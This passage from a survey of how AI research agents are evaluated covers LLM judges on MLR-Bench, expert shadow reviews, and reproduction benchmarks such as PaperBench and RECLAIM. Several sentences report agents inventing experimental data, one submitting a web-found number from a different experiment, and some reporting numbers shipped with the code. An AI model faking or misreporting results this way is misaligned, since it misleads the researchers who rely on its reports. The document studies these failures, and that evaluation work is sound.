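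Poor implementation causes a different kind of error. A high score shows that something in the code worked, even if it wasn't the stated idea. A low score may mean that the idea is bad or that the agent couldn't build it. Running ideas therefore confirms good ones more reliably than it rules out bad ones.

A low score is weaker evidence against an idea when the agent often fails with ideas that are known to work, and ResearchGym's hints offer a way to measure how often that happens. The hidden methods were good enough for major conferences, yet ResearchGym reports no case in which the agent beat the baselines when given hints. A low score from that agent on an unproven idea would have been almost no evidence about whether the idea was good.

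Having several agents implement each idea would help. If an agent fails to build a good idea 40% of the time, and failures are independent, three agents will all fail only about 6% of the time. In practice they would all fail more often, because a difficult idea is difficult for every agent. Using three agents also triples the cost.

Reading ideas first to choose which ones to run can reduce the work involved, and Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict the results. But this helps only if the predictions are accurate. If Si and colleagues had used their reviewers' excitement to decide which AI ideas deserved 100 hours of work, they might well have kept the wrong ones.

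## Grading open-ended research as a finished paper

The ideas in the previous section all had a number to improve, such as a loss or a validation accuracy, but much research has no such number. For example, a workshop's call for papers on building trust in language models leaves the agent to decide which question to study, what data to use and what would count as an answer. Running the agent's code can't establish how good the answer is, because the agent chose the test and can look successful by picking easy data or a weak baseline. Someone has to judge whether the experiment was worth doing and whether it supports the conclusion.

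### From a workshop call to a paper

In MLR-Bench, language models make that judgment. Chen and colleagues built its 201 tasks from three years of workshops at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, another major machine-learning conference. Each task consists of a workshop's overview and its list of topics. Their scaffold, MLR-Agent, takes a model through four stages:

1. **Idea.** The model describes a research idea in up to 200 words.
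2. **Proposal.** A search model finds at least ten related papers, and the model under test expands the idea into a plan of about 2,000 words.
3. **Experiment.** Claude Code writes and runs the code on a server with four GPUs. Its instructions forbid invented data.
4. **Paper.** The model writes up the results, with figures and references.

For the workshop on trust, one model proposed TrustPath, a system that checks a language model's answers against trusted sources, shows users which passages may be wrong and learns from their corrections. The idea is sensible in principle, but fully testing it would require users, which a coding agent on a server doesn't have.

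Chen and colleagues tested models on each stage separately and on whole projects. Only the idea and proposal stages cover all 201 tasks. For everything that involves an experiment, they picked ten tasks by hand, all from ICLR 2025 workshops. Seven of the ten are about trustworthy AI, and none is about reinforcement learning, computer vision or AI for science, although the full set includes all three.

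### High marks for ideas, low marks for papers

Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score each piece of work from 1 to 10, and the benchmark averages their scores. For a whole project, they score clarity, novelty, soundness and significance, then give a separate overall score, which a single serious flaw can lower.

The judges also see the log of an experiment and the code behind a finished paper. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* shows how much this can matter with an example from AstaBench, a set of tests for scientific agents. In 16% of the rubric assessments in its end-to-end test, the paper appeared to meet the requirement but the code or other files contradicted it.

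| What the judges scored | Tasks | Models | Overall score, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 201 | 6 | 7.68–8.11 |
| Proposal | 201 | 6 | 7.50–8.17 |
| Paper written from supplied results | 10 | 3 | 5.90–6.60 |
| Whole project | 10 | 3 | 3.75–4.70 |

Whole projects scored lowest on soundness, at 3.35 to 4.05. In the rubric, a 3 or 4 means that most of the experimental results are unreliable. Every model scored at least 7.40 on clarity and at least 6.75 on novelty. The low soundness scores fit Chen and colleagues' finding that many of the results rested on made-up data.

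The drop from about 8 to about 4 doesn't measure how much quality is lost between the idea and the paper, because the rows use different rubrics and tasks. The high scores are also suspect. The Claude judge gave an overall score of exactly 8 to all 201 of o4-mini's proposals and all 201 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though some proposals must have been better than others.

Newer models also tend to be too generous with proposals. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether 12 frontier models could tell methodologically sound proposals from unsound ones. With an ordinary prompt, they accepted 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. A much stricter prompt cut this to 19.9%, but the models then recognised only 36.2% of the high-soundness proposals. Most of the labels came from conference reviewers' soundness scores, which are imperfect because the reviewers had seen the full papers with their results.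 The models were still too optimistic when compared against labels from experts who had read only the proposals.

### Ten experts and a test that found no difference

To check their judges, Chen and colleagues recruited ten experts who had reviewed for major conferences. Two experts scored each paper with the same rubric and had access to its code. For each criterion, the team compared how far the LLM judge's scores were from the experts' with how far the two experts' scores were from each other. They found no significant difference on any of the five criteria using a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. They concluded that the judge agrees with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agree with each other.

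The lack of a significant difference doesn't establish equivalence, an objection *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* also makes. The main experiment produced only 30 papers, ten from each of three models, and a test on a sample that small can miss a real difference. To show equivalence, the team would have had to decide in advance how large a gap they could tolerate, such as half a point, and then collect enough reviews to show that the true gap was smaller.

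A larger sample wouldn't fix another problem, which is that a useless judge can pass this comparison. Suppose two reviewers score three papers:

| Paper | First reviewer | Second reviewer | A judge that always gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The reviewers' scores differ by 2 points on every paper, but they agree that C is the best paper and A the worst. The judge hasn't read the papers and can't rank them, yet its scores differ from the reviewers' by only 1 point on average, which makes it seem to agree with the reviewers better than they agree with each other. Checking whether its scores rise and fall with theirs would reveal the problem.

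Human reviewers often disagree, which makes the comparison easier to pass. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* cites two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

### When two judges pick opposite winners

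The clearest evidence against the judge is in Chen and colleagues' appendix. They compared MLR-Agent on the ten tasks with AI Scientist V2, another agent that takes a project from idea to paper. Both agents used o4-mini, except that MLR-Agent used Claude Code for the experiments.

| Judge | Soundness, AI Scientist V2 | Soundness, MLR-Agent | Overall, AI Scientist V2 | Overall, MLR-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
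| Gemini | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude | 2.4 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

The Gemini and Claude judges rank the two agents in opposite orders on soundness. The Gemini judge puts AI Scientist V2 ahead by 3.0 points, and the Claude judge puts MLR-Agent ahead by 3.2. Averaging the scores hides this disagreement and makes the agents look almost equal. A difference in strictness alone wouldn't explain it, because a stricter judge would lower both agents' scores without changing their order.

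The Claude judge may have favoured Claude Code's work, since Claude Code also ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini judge may have detected invented data in MLR-Agent's code that the Claude judge missed. Both could be true, but neither explains why the Claude judge scored AI Scientist V2 so low. The experts' reviews could help settle this if they covered both agents, but the published comparison gives only the size of the gaps between scores, not which agent the experts preferred.

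The two judges also scored the three models in the main test differently. The Gemini judge's overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 3.5 and the Claude judge's from 5.2 to 5.9, so a reported average of 4 falls outside both ranges. The judges' scores for each model were at least 2.4 points apart, while the average scores of the best and worst models differed by less than 1 point.

### Newer models and a larger panel

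The newest scores for whole projects on MLR-Bench seem to come from Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), whose paper *YouRA* presents a research agent of the same name. The agent keeps its hypotheses, failed attempts and evidence in permanent files, so later stages don't have to rely on a long conversation. The researchers ran it and the two older agents on the same ten tasks and averaged the scores from four judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the overall scores.

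| Model | MLR-Agent | AI Scientist V2 | YouRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.10 | 3.62 | 4.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.62 | 4.28 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.42 | 3.88 | 5.05 |

The order of the two older agents changes again, this time depending on the model they use. YouRA leads in all three rows, and its lead over each rival is statistically significant across the 30 combinations of model and task. However, these are its developers' own results, and the agents had different tools and token budgets. YouRA also had a second model, GPT-5.2, to direct its work.

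When a project was too long for a judge, Woo and colleagues cut the code, result files and logs from the end. This could hurt a project with a lot of evidence, because the missing part might contain the support for its claims. They also acknowledge that nobody has compared their new panel with human reviewers.

In a separate test, the judges chose between pairs of papers, seeing each pair in both orders. A verdict counted as a tie if the judge's preference changed with the order. YouRA won 55 comparisons against AI Scientist V2, lost 27 and tied 38, nearly a third of the total.

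The panel's scores can't be compared with those from 2025. MLR-Agent scored 4.70 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet that year, more than the panel gave it with any of three newer Claude models. This is probably because the new judges are stricter, not because the newer models did worse research. Having the new judges regrade the 2025 papers would test this.

Woo and colleagues also had a Gemini model score ideas for all 201 tasks. With Sonnet 4.5, MLR-Agent's ideas scored significantly higher than YouRA's, but its finished papers scored lower. Si and colleagues' human study likewise found that ratings of a proposal were a poor guide to the finished project.

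### Grading by people who had studied the same question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* uses what it calls a shadow evaluation, in which researchers grade an agent's work on a question they have just spent months answering themselves. They may be the people best able to judge it. The study used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Their authors turned a central question of each paper into a task, without hinting at a solution, and later reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

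In one task, on language model personas, the agent had to find out whether changing a model's weights could control separate character traits, and whether those traits could be combined. The other task concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differs from the examples it was given, so the agent had to design an alarm that detects changes in the data that reduce accuracy and ignores harmless ones.

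Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate GPU budget and full web access. It could also ask for reviews from a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, apart from one scaffold bug the researchers had to fix. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The persona agent also found that training a model to adopt a style typical of misaligned models didn't make it give misaligned answers, a result its reviewer thought significant.

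Even so, the authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1.

### Why the authors rejected both papers

The persona agent studied five seemingly hand-picked traits, such as formality and cheerfulness. It trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mostly by counting such words. David Africa, who co-wrote the original paper, pointed out that this could exaggerate how well the method worked. In a fair comparison, the agent's approach was also no better than an existing one that changes a model's internal activity instead of its weights, so he didn't see a use for it.

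The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. It beat two established methods on artificial changes to the data, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is chance) on real ones. Nguyen also thought it largely repeated published work.

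Judging from the logs, both agents seem to have given up on their best ideas too early. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent used small experiments to rule out six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days refining a negative result. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

More criticism didn't help. Across fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. But it mixed serious flaws with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Its verdicts don't show that an LLM reviewer can recognise bad research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

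### How much two rejections can establish

Two failures are weak evidence about a success rate. An agent that succeeds on 30% of such questions would fail on two in a row 49% of the time (0.7²), and one that succeeds on 70% would still do so 9% of the time. The reviews are stronger evidence than the count of failures alone, because neither paper came close to acceptance and both agents failed in similar ways. The researchers also repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with a real rather than artificial shift between the examples and the new data. But it spent its whole budget for model use in just over two days and again produced no new contribution.

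The reviewers helped run the study, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. The team published the reviews so that other experts could check them, and also released the persona agent's paper and logs. It withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the original paper was still private.

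The study's biggest gap is the lack of a human comparison. The original authors had months, and nobody gave another researcher the same question and six days. That researcher might also have written a paper that NeurIPS would reject. The result therefore shows that these agents couldn't do the authors' job in six days, but not how they compare with a person working under the same limits. The researchers plan to test some of the models released since.

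### Choosing between a cheap judge and an expert one

An LLM judge can score hundreds of papers that cost a dollar or two each to produce. A shadow evaluation has a budget of thousands of dollars per question and needs experts who can spend days on a review. It also needs a steady supply of unpublished papers, because a question is no longer protected against contamination once the original paper comes out. The persona paper is already public, so later models may have been trained on it.

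Contamination can affect MLR-Bench even though it has no answer key to leak. Papers from the ICLR 2025 workshops have been online since 2025. A newer model trained on one of them could present that paper's idea as new, and a judge that doesn't recognise the idea would give it a high mark for novelty.

Blind peer review avoids the bias of reviewers who know a machine wrote the paper. AI Scientist V2's developers submitted three papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The number of submissions matters because a developer could submit dozens of papers and announce only the one that was accepted.

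*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* describes FIRE-Bench, which gives agents the question behind a published finding, such as where in a long prompt a model makes best use of information, and compares their conclusions with the original ones. This avoids asking for an opinion on quality and makes grading easier, but the answers are public and an agent gets no credit for finding something new.

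The expensive reviews could also help test the cheap LLM judges. Researchers could give a judge the agents' two rejected papers and the two human papers on the same questions, without saying which is which. Four papers would be too few to approve a judge, but a judge that preferred the agents' papers would be a poor choice for ranking agents on the other 201 tasks.

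## Telling a failed agent from an irreproducible paper

The researchers who rejected the agents' papers could compare them with their own answers. A benchmark in which an agent repeats published research also has an answer, the number in the paper. But if the agent doesn't reach that number, the fault may lie with the agent, the machine or the paper. People face the same difficulty. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without the authors' code and succeeded with 162.

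### Rerunning, rebuilding and testing a claim

Researchers use the word "reproduction" for three different tasks:

- **Rerunning released code.** The agent gets the authors' program and data and has to make them work again. Success shows that the program still gives the reported number. If the program trains on its own test data by mistake, a rerun repeats the mistake.
- **Rebuilding a method.** The agent gets the paper and writes the program itself. Success shows that the description is complete enough to follow. It is also better evidence for the result, because new code is unlikely to contain the same bug.
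- **Testing a claim.** The question is whether the paper's conclusion holds, which may take other random seeds, other data or a fairer baseline. A claim can survive even if its number doesn't. A method may score two points less than the paper reports and still beat every rival.

An agent can fail at any of these for several reasons, and each reason calls for a different check.

| Cause | Check that helps to identify it |
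|---|---|
| Agent error | Another agent or a person succeeds on the same machine |
| Broken environment | The authors' own code crashes there too |
| Missing data or checkpoints (saved model weights) | The link is dead, or the files need permission or payment |
| Underspecified paper | Competent people fill the gap differently and get different numbers |
| Hardware or random variation | Repeated runs of correct code differ by as much as the agent's miss |
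| False claim | Several independent, correct attempts agree with each other but not with the paper |

A false claim is the hardest cause of a failed reproduction to establish, because establishing it means ruling out all the others. Salunkhe and colleagues mention that when agents took part in a challenge to reproduce papers from ICML 2026, the organisers rechecked every alleged falsification.

### CORE-Bench: when the code is known to work

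CORE-Bench, from 2024, tests whether agents can rerun released code. Its 45 test tasks cover computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and come from Code Ocean, a site where researchers publish code, data and software as one runnable package. The builders kept only papers whose code they had confirmed to be reproducible. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, but no instructions for setting up the software. It must then answer a question about the output, such as which group of patients has the highest median on some measure.

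Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues show in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) that agents can now solve nearly all of the benchmark. They first had to repair it, because logs from strong agents revealed errors in 15 tasks (including wrong reference answers and unsolvable questions) and shortcuts in 20. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected set, and several agents built on OpenAI models missed only one. Two of 12 agents also solved all 19 tasks in a second set, drawn mainly from engineering, physics and economics.

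The code behind every task in the corrected set works, so an agent's failure there is almost no evidence that the paper is irreproducible. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. It solved every task in at least one scaffold.

One paper produced different results with different agents. Its program crashed when the path to the working folder was too long, because the operating system limits certain addresses to 108 bytes. In both Codex and OpenCode, GPT-5.4 found the cause, changed one setting and finished. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data were broken. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published result instead of repairing them, and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code calculated the right number but ran out of time before submitting it.

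Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures across several models and scaffolds. In 18, the agent calculated the wrong quantity. In 17 it ran out of time, 14 of them after repeatedly attempting a repair. In 7 it gave up, in 6 it couldn't install the software, and in 5 it fell back on reading a figure or searching the web. The other 3 were rounding or formatting errors. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they made a targeted repair to the paper's code, and 68% of the time when they rewrote it. The gap was about the same on the 26 papers where agents tried both, so it isn't just because agents rewrite the hardest programs.

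A person's failure to reproduce a result is also weak evidence that the paper is irreproducible. In a separate experiment, five members of the team tried to reproduce results from 20 other papers, with and without an agent. Without the agent, they took about twice as long, and 5 of their 25 attempts reached the three-hour limit, compared with none of the 25 attempts with it.

### PaperBench: rebuilding the method

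*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024. The agent may browse the web but not look at the authors' code. It has to write its own code from scratch, including a script that runs all the experiments. Each paper's authors helped write an addendum that fills in missing details, which makes an underspecified paper a less likely cause of failure.

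When the agent has finished, the benchmark copies its work to a fresh virtual machine and runs the script there. An LLM judge then marks the outcome against a rubric that the builders wrote with one of the paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree. The top is the whole replication, the branches are the paper's contributions and their parts, and the leaves are single requirements that the work either meets or doesn't. There are 8,316 leaves in total, of three types:

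- **Code development:** the code appears to implement something correctly.
- **Execution:** the script actually ran a particular experiment.
- **Result match:** the output agrees with a particular result in the paper.

A leaf scores 1 or 0. Every node above the leaves gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it:

score of a node = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where sₖ is the score of the k-th node below and wₖ is its weight. The calculation starts at the leaves and works upwards.

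In an invented example, a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a smaller one with weight 1. Each experiment has a code leaf with weight 1, an execution leaf with weight 1 and a result leaf with weight 2. An agent writes correct code for both experiments but runs only the main one, and its result doesn't match the paper's. The main experiment scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 50%, and the smaller one scores 1/4, or 25%. The total is (3 × 50% + 1 × 25%) / 4, or about 44%, even though the agent reproduced neither result.

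The total therefore measures progress, not the share of findings that an agent reproduced. The leaf types are more useful for diagnosis because they distinguish an agent that passes the code leaves but fails the execution leaves from one that runs everything and gets the wrong numbers. Many agents in 2025 probably never tried the full experiments, since their scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of an allowed 12 hours.

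The best of those agents, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. So even experts can spend two days on a paper, with clarifications from its authors, and still fall well short of a full replication.

Newer scores are hard to compare with these because many come from reduced versions of the benchmark. PaperBench Code-Dev grades only the rubric's code leaves and runs nothing, which cuts the cost of grading by about 85%. On this version o1 scored 43.4%, and its scores on individual papers correlated only weakly with those on the full benchmark (r = 0.48). The 93% that Lin and colleagues cite for Qwen3.8-Max is also a code-only score. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a subset of Code-Dev and stops agents after an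 hour, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex on ten papers. The website LLM Stats lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5 without specifying the version. We can't tell from any of these scores how far agents have improved on the original 21.0%.

### RECLAIM: papers as their authors left them

CORE-Bench always supplies working code, and PaperBench always withholds it. Salunkhe and colleagues let the authors' own releases decide. They took a random sample of 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, had a language model look for each paper's code, data and weights, and checked 200 candidates by hand before choosing 100. Those papers fall into three tiers:

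- **Run** (34 papers): the code, data and trained weights are available.
- **Retrain** (33 papers): the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model.
- **Reimplement** (33 papers): the code is missing, so the agent has to write it.

Each paper has one target, which was fixed before any agent started and comes from the cheapest experiment that supports the paper's central claim. For example, one paper presents a way to adapt an image model without the usual backward pass through the network, and its target is 79.42% accuracy on satellite images. The agent knows this number but has to work out the exact settings from the paper. Claude Sonnet 5 then grades the logs and saved outputs. It can recalculate a score from them but doesn't rerun the experiment.

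| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |

Each agent tried each paper once. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so we can infer little from these results about the best agents of 2026.

All four agents did worst when they had no code, but the missing code may not be the only reason. Eight of the Reimplement papers and none of the Run papers need more than 32 hours on an H100 GPU, and scores fell as the required computing rose. Agents left most of their computing budget unused, so the papers that needed more computing were probably also more complicated.

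### Who was responsible for the failures

The study labels most runs by the main thing that happened. The counts below are from the study, and the causes are inferences from its definitions.

| What happened | Runs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the target | 72 | |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 76 | Agent, random variation, hardware or paper |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 | Agent |
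| Ran a different experiment | 46 | Agent |
| Measured the wrong model, dataset or split | 38 | Agent, or a release that contradicts the paper |
| Stopped before producing a number | 31 | Agent or environment |
| Couldn't get the software to work | 24 | Environment, agent or both |
| Never started the experiment | 13 | Agent |
| Reported a number that came with the code | 9 | Agent |
| No label | 28 | Unknown |

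The agent was clearly at fault in 131 runs, or about 44% of the labelled failures. In one of them, MiniMax-M2.7 rebuilt a paper's baseline and got 54.2% accuracy instead of the reported 61.4%. Despite this warning sign, the agent kept building on its faulty baseline and finished at 40.8%, against a target of 65.9%.

Software failures are harder to assign. Five of MiniMax's eight software failures in the Run tier came from packages that had no prebuilt version for the cluster's ARM processors. DeepSeek ran into the same problem but in one case got around it by compiling the package itself.

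The 76 runs that missed the target are the hardest failures to attribute. Nobody had reproduced the papers on the same cluster, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell an agent's mistake from ordinary variation. They considered having people reproduce every paper but decided it would take too much work. These runs, a quarter of the labelled failures, therefore can't count as evidence against either the agents or the papers.

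### When the number matches but the claim is in doubt

A success can also be ambiguous. One Run paper proposes LayerNorm Scaling, which changes how a language model rescales values inside its layers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the released code with an earlier copy submitted for peer review and found that the program converted the method's name to lower case and then looked for it in capitals, so the method never switched on.

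After fixing this, the agent reached a perplexity of 24.93, against 25.76 in the paper. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The grader accepted this as a reproduction. But the agent's baseline, without the method, reached 25.07, against 26.73 in the paper. The method's advantage had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14, with one run on each side, which gives little support to the claim that the method helps.

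The tolerance adds to the problem. If a paper states no tolerance, RECLAIM accepts results within 5% of a target of this kind. For a target perplexity of 25.76, the accepted range extends up to 27.05 and includes the paper's baseline. A model trained without the paper's method could therefore fall within the range, and only the grader's inspection of the code would reveal that the method was missing.

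A tolerance set as a fixed percentage of the target is also stricter for some measures than for others. Another paper's target is an average precision of 98.89%, so the tolerance is almost 5 points. Muse Spark 1.2 ran that experiment with five seeds and got results between 98.88% and 98.92%. If the paper had instead reported an error rate of 1.11%, the tolerance under the same rule would have been only 0.06 points.

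### Reading EXP-Bench's crashes

Kon and colleagues sorted the failures in EXP-Bench by phase. During execution, 29.4% were errors in the environment or its dependencies (the software a program needs), and 23.8% were errors in scripts and files. A missing setup script accounted for 7.0%, and faulty operations on arrays of numbers for 3.2%. The percentages for all phases add up to far more than 100%, so they are not shares of a single total.

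Such labels describe where a run stopped without showing who caused it. Some programs crashed because PyTorch was missing. The agent may have forgotten to list it, or the container may have lacked something the task promised. Other programs tried to load a checkpoint that didn't exist, perhaps because the agent had never trained the model or because the authors had never released it. In another case, a library didn't recognise a model's name. The cause could be a typo, a change in the library or a missing file that normally registers the name.

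When an agent's run crashes, running the reference solution in the same container often shows why. If the reference solution works, the agent's changes probably caused the crash. If it fails in the same way, the benchmark needs repair. This comparison isn't possible for the EXP-Bench tasks that have no reference scripts.

### Checking the reference before grading the agent

A benchmark builder can prevent much of this uncertainty before any agent starts:

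1. Choose the exact result to reproduce, including the data, settings and measure.
2. Run the reference solution at least five times, with different seeds, on the hardware that the agents will use. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they reran the human speedrun records.
3. Set the tolerance from the spread of those runs.
4. Run a version that should fail, such as the baseline without the new method. If it passes, choose a different target or compare the method with the baseline directly.
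5. Record every result that the reference solution can't reproduce, along with the suspected cause.
6. Rerun each agent's code in a fresh container, with seeds that the agent didn't choose.

For the third step, a suitable range for one new run is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where m is the mean of the n reference runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution that allows for the small number of runs. If results are normally distributed, a correct run should fall inside a 95% range 19 times out of 20. With five reference runs, the margin is about 3.04 standard deviations, compared with the two that RExBench allows, and with ten it is about 2.37.

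Papers without code need extra work, because somebody has to write the reference solution first, as experts did for RExBench.

### A worked example

Suppose a paper reports that a new loss function raises an image classifier's accuracy from 81.0% to 84.0%. The builder runs the paper's code five times and gets 82.6%, 82.9%, 83.1%, 83.4% and 83.5%. The mean is 83.1% and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the accepted range is about 82.0% to 84.2%. Five runs of the baseline all score between 80.6% and 81.3%, below that range. A tolerance of 5% around the published 84.0% would have accepted all five baseline runs.

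The builder then reruns the code of four agents:

| Agent | Result in a fresh container | What the builder finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83.6% | The code uses the new loss | Reproduced |
| B | 81.1% | The code defines the new loss but never uses it | Agent error |
| C | Crash | A library is missing from the agent's list, and the reference solution runs | Agent error |
| D | 81.8% | The code is correct, and five runs average 82.7% | Random variation |

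Agent D needs a narrower range, because an average of five runs varies less than a single run. That range is about 82.5% to 83.7%, so D passes. The builder should decide in advance which agents get extra runs. Otherwise, it would be easy to keep rerunning a favourite until it passed.

A second paper reports 91.0%, but its reference solution averages 86.2% on the builder's machine, even with the authors' versions of the software. The builder can't call the claim false, because the authors may have used a setting they forgot to report. But it would be wrong to fail an agent for scoring 86%, since the authors' own code scores no higher.

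### The papers that a benchmark leaves out

The easiest way to handle a paper that won't reproduce is to drop it, as CORE-Bench did. This makes grading clearer, because any remaining failure comes from the agent or the benchmark. But the score then applies only to papers that somebody has already managed to run.

Suppose a benchmark builder tries 200 papers and keeps the 120 that reproduce. An agent that succeeds on 108 of those scores 90%. Its success rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 54%, if it would fail on all 80 excluded papers, to 94%, if it could repair them all. The benchmark gives no information about where in that range the true rate lies.

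Dropping those papers also means the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can recognise a discrepancy instead of adjusting its work until the numbers agree. An agent that declares every paper reproducible will always be right about the paper, though it may still get the number wrong. To test this skill, a builder could keep the second paper in a separate group, where an agent passes if it gets about 86% and reports that this doesn't match the published 91%.

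RECLAIM avoids part of the selection problem because its builders checked that the materials were available but didn't require the result to reproduce. However, its equal tiers don't match the mix of papers at the conference. Among the 687 papers that the language model could fully verify, 33% belonged to Run, 44% to Retrain and 13% to Reimplement. Weighting the tiers by those shares raises DeepSeek's overall rate from 27% to about 30%.

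Even that figure leaves out many papers. The language model couldn't fully verify 313 of the original 1,000, and the builders excluded papers with inaccessible materials, papers that need a paid model, and experiments that take more than 96 GPU-hours. Within each compute band, they also favoured experiments that need less compute. An agent might do much worse on the excluded papers, and nobody outside the original team could start on some of them.

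## Deciding how much computing to spend

Salunkhe and colleagues left out experiments that take more than 96 GPU-hours. Anyone who grades research by running it has to set such limits, and each limit changes what the scores mean.

### What a cost per task includes

Testing an agent costs money in three ways. The model's provider charges for the tokens the model reads and writes. The agent's experiments use GPU time. Grading uses more computing to rerun the agent's code, and often more tokens for an LLM judge.

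Published costs often include only the agent's tokens. Kon and colleagues report an average cost per EXP-Bench task of $0.55 for o3-mini and $10.15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both in OpenHands. These figures leave out GPU time and any extra model calls that the scaffold makes internally. Each agent could use four Nvidia A40 GPUs for up to 40 minutes per task, or about 1,230 GPU-hours over the 461 tasks. Most runs ended sooner, but at o3-mini's average of 25 minutes, a full pass through the benchmark would still use about 765 GPU-hours and roughly $250 in tokens.

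Chen and colleagues report a cost of $1.15 to $2.40 per paper for MLR-Bench. That figure probably leaves out the GPUs too, since it would cover little rental time on a four-GPU server. It may also leave out any token charges from the agent's experiments, which their instructions allow to call paid models such as GPT-4o-mini. Those charges would be separate from the agent's own.

A single budget for everything avoids these gaps. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites a research agent's code and keeps the versions that score best. On most of the paper's tests, each agent gets a fixed number of dollars per task to spend on both tokens and experiments. The final version of the agent sends the model much shorter prompts than the first, about 50 times shorter on one benchmark, which leaves more money for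 experiments. Under a limit on search steps, like the 20 steps in the speedrun benchmark, shorter prompts would not allow the agent to run more experiments.

A dollar budget also favours cheap models, which can make more attempts for the same money. While developing their agents, Srikanth and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash matched or slightly outperformed more expensive models. On MLE-bench, with $20 per task, Claude Fable 5 was the strongest of three models. A ranking at $5 may not hold at $20, though the tasks also differed, so these results don't prove that the budget changed the order.

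### The bill for a speedrun

With 20 search steps of up to an hour each, an agent in the speedrun benchmark could occupy eight H100s for 20 hours on a single task. Zhao and colleagues report an average of about 10 hours. Testing one model with one scaffold and one type of hint, once on each task, therefore takes

19 tasks × 10 hours × 8 GPUs = 1,520 H100-hours.

The cost in dollars depends on the provider's rental price. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, it would be $3,040, or $9,120 for three repeats, excluding the cost of tokens.

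The full study had 6,840 agent runs: 19 tasks, six hint settings, five search methods, four models and three repeats. At 10 hours each on eight GPUs, they add up to about 547,000 H100-hours. But the paper gives the total as "6,840 × 8" H100-hours, or about 55,000, which would be right only if the average run had taken one hour instead of ten. At the assumed price, the higher total would cost about $1.1 million and the lower one about $110,000.

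Checking a speedrun result takes much less computing than finding it. METR's 40 reruns of a script that trains in about 86 seconds take roughly an hour on eight GPUs, or 8 GPU-hours, plus the time to start each run. But on benchmarks where an agent submits a single long experiment, rerunning it takes as much computing as the original run.

### Shorter experiments and stricter limits

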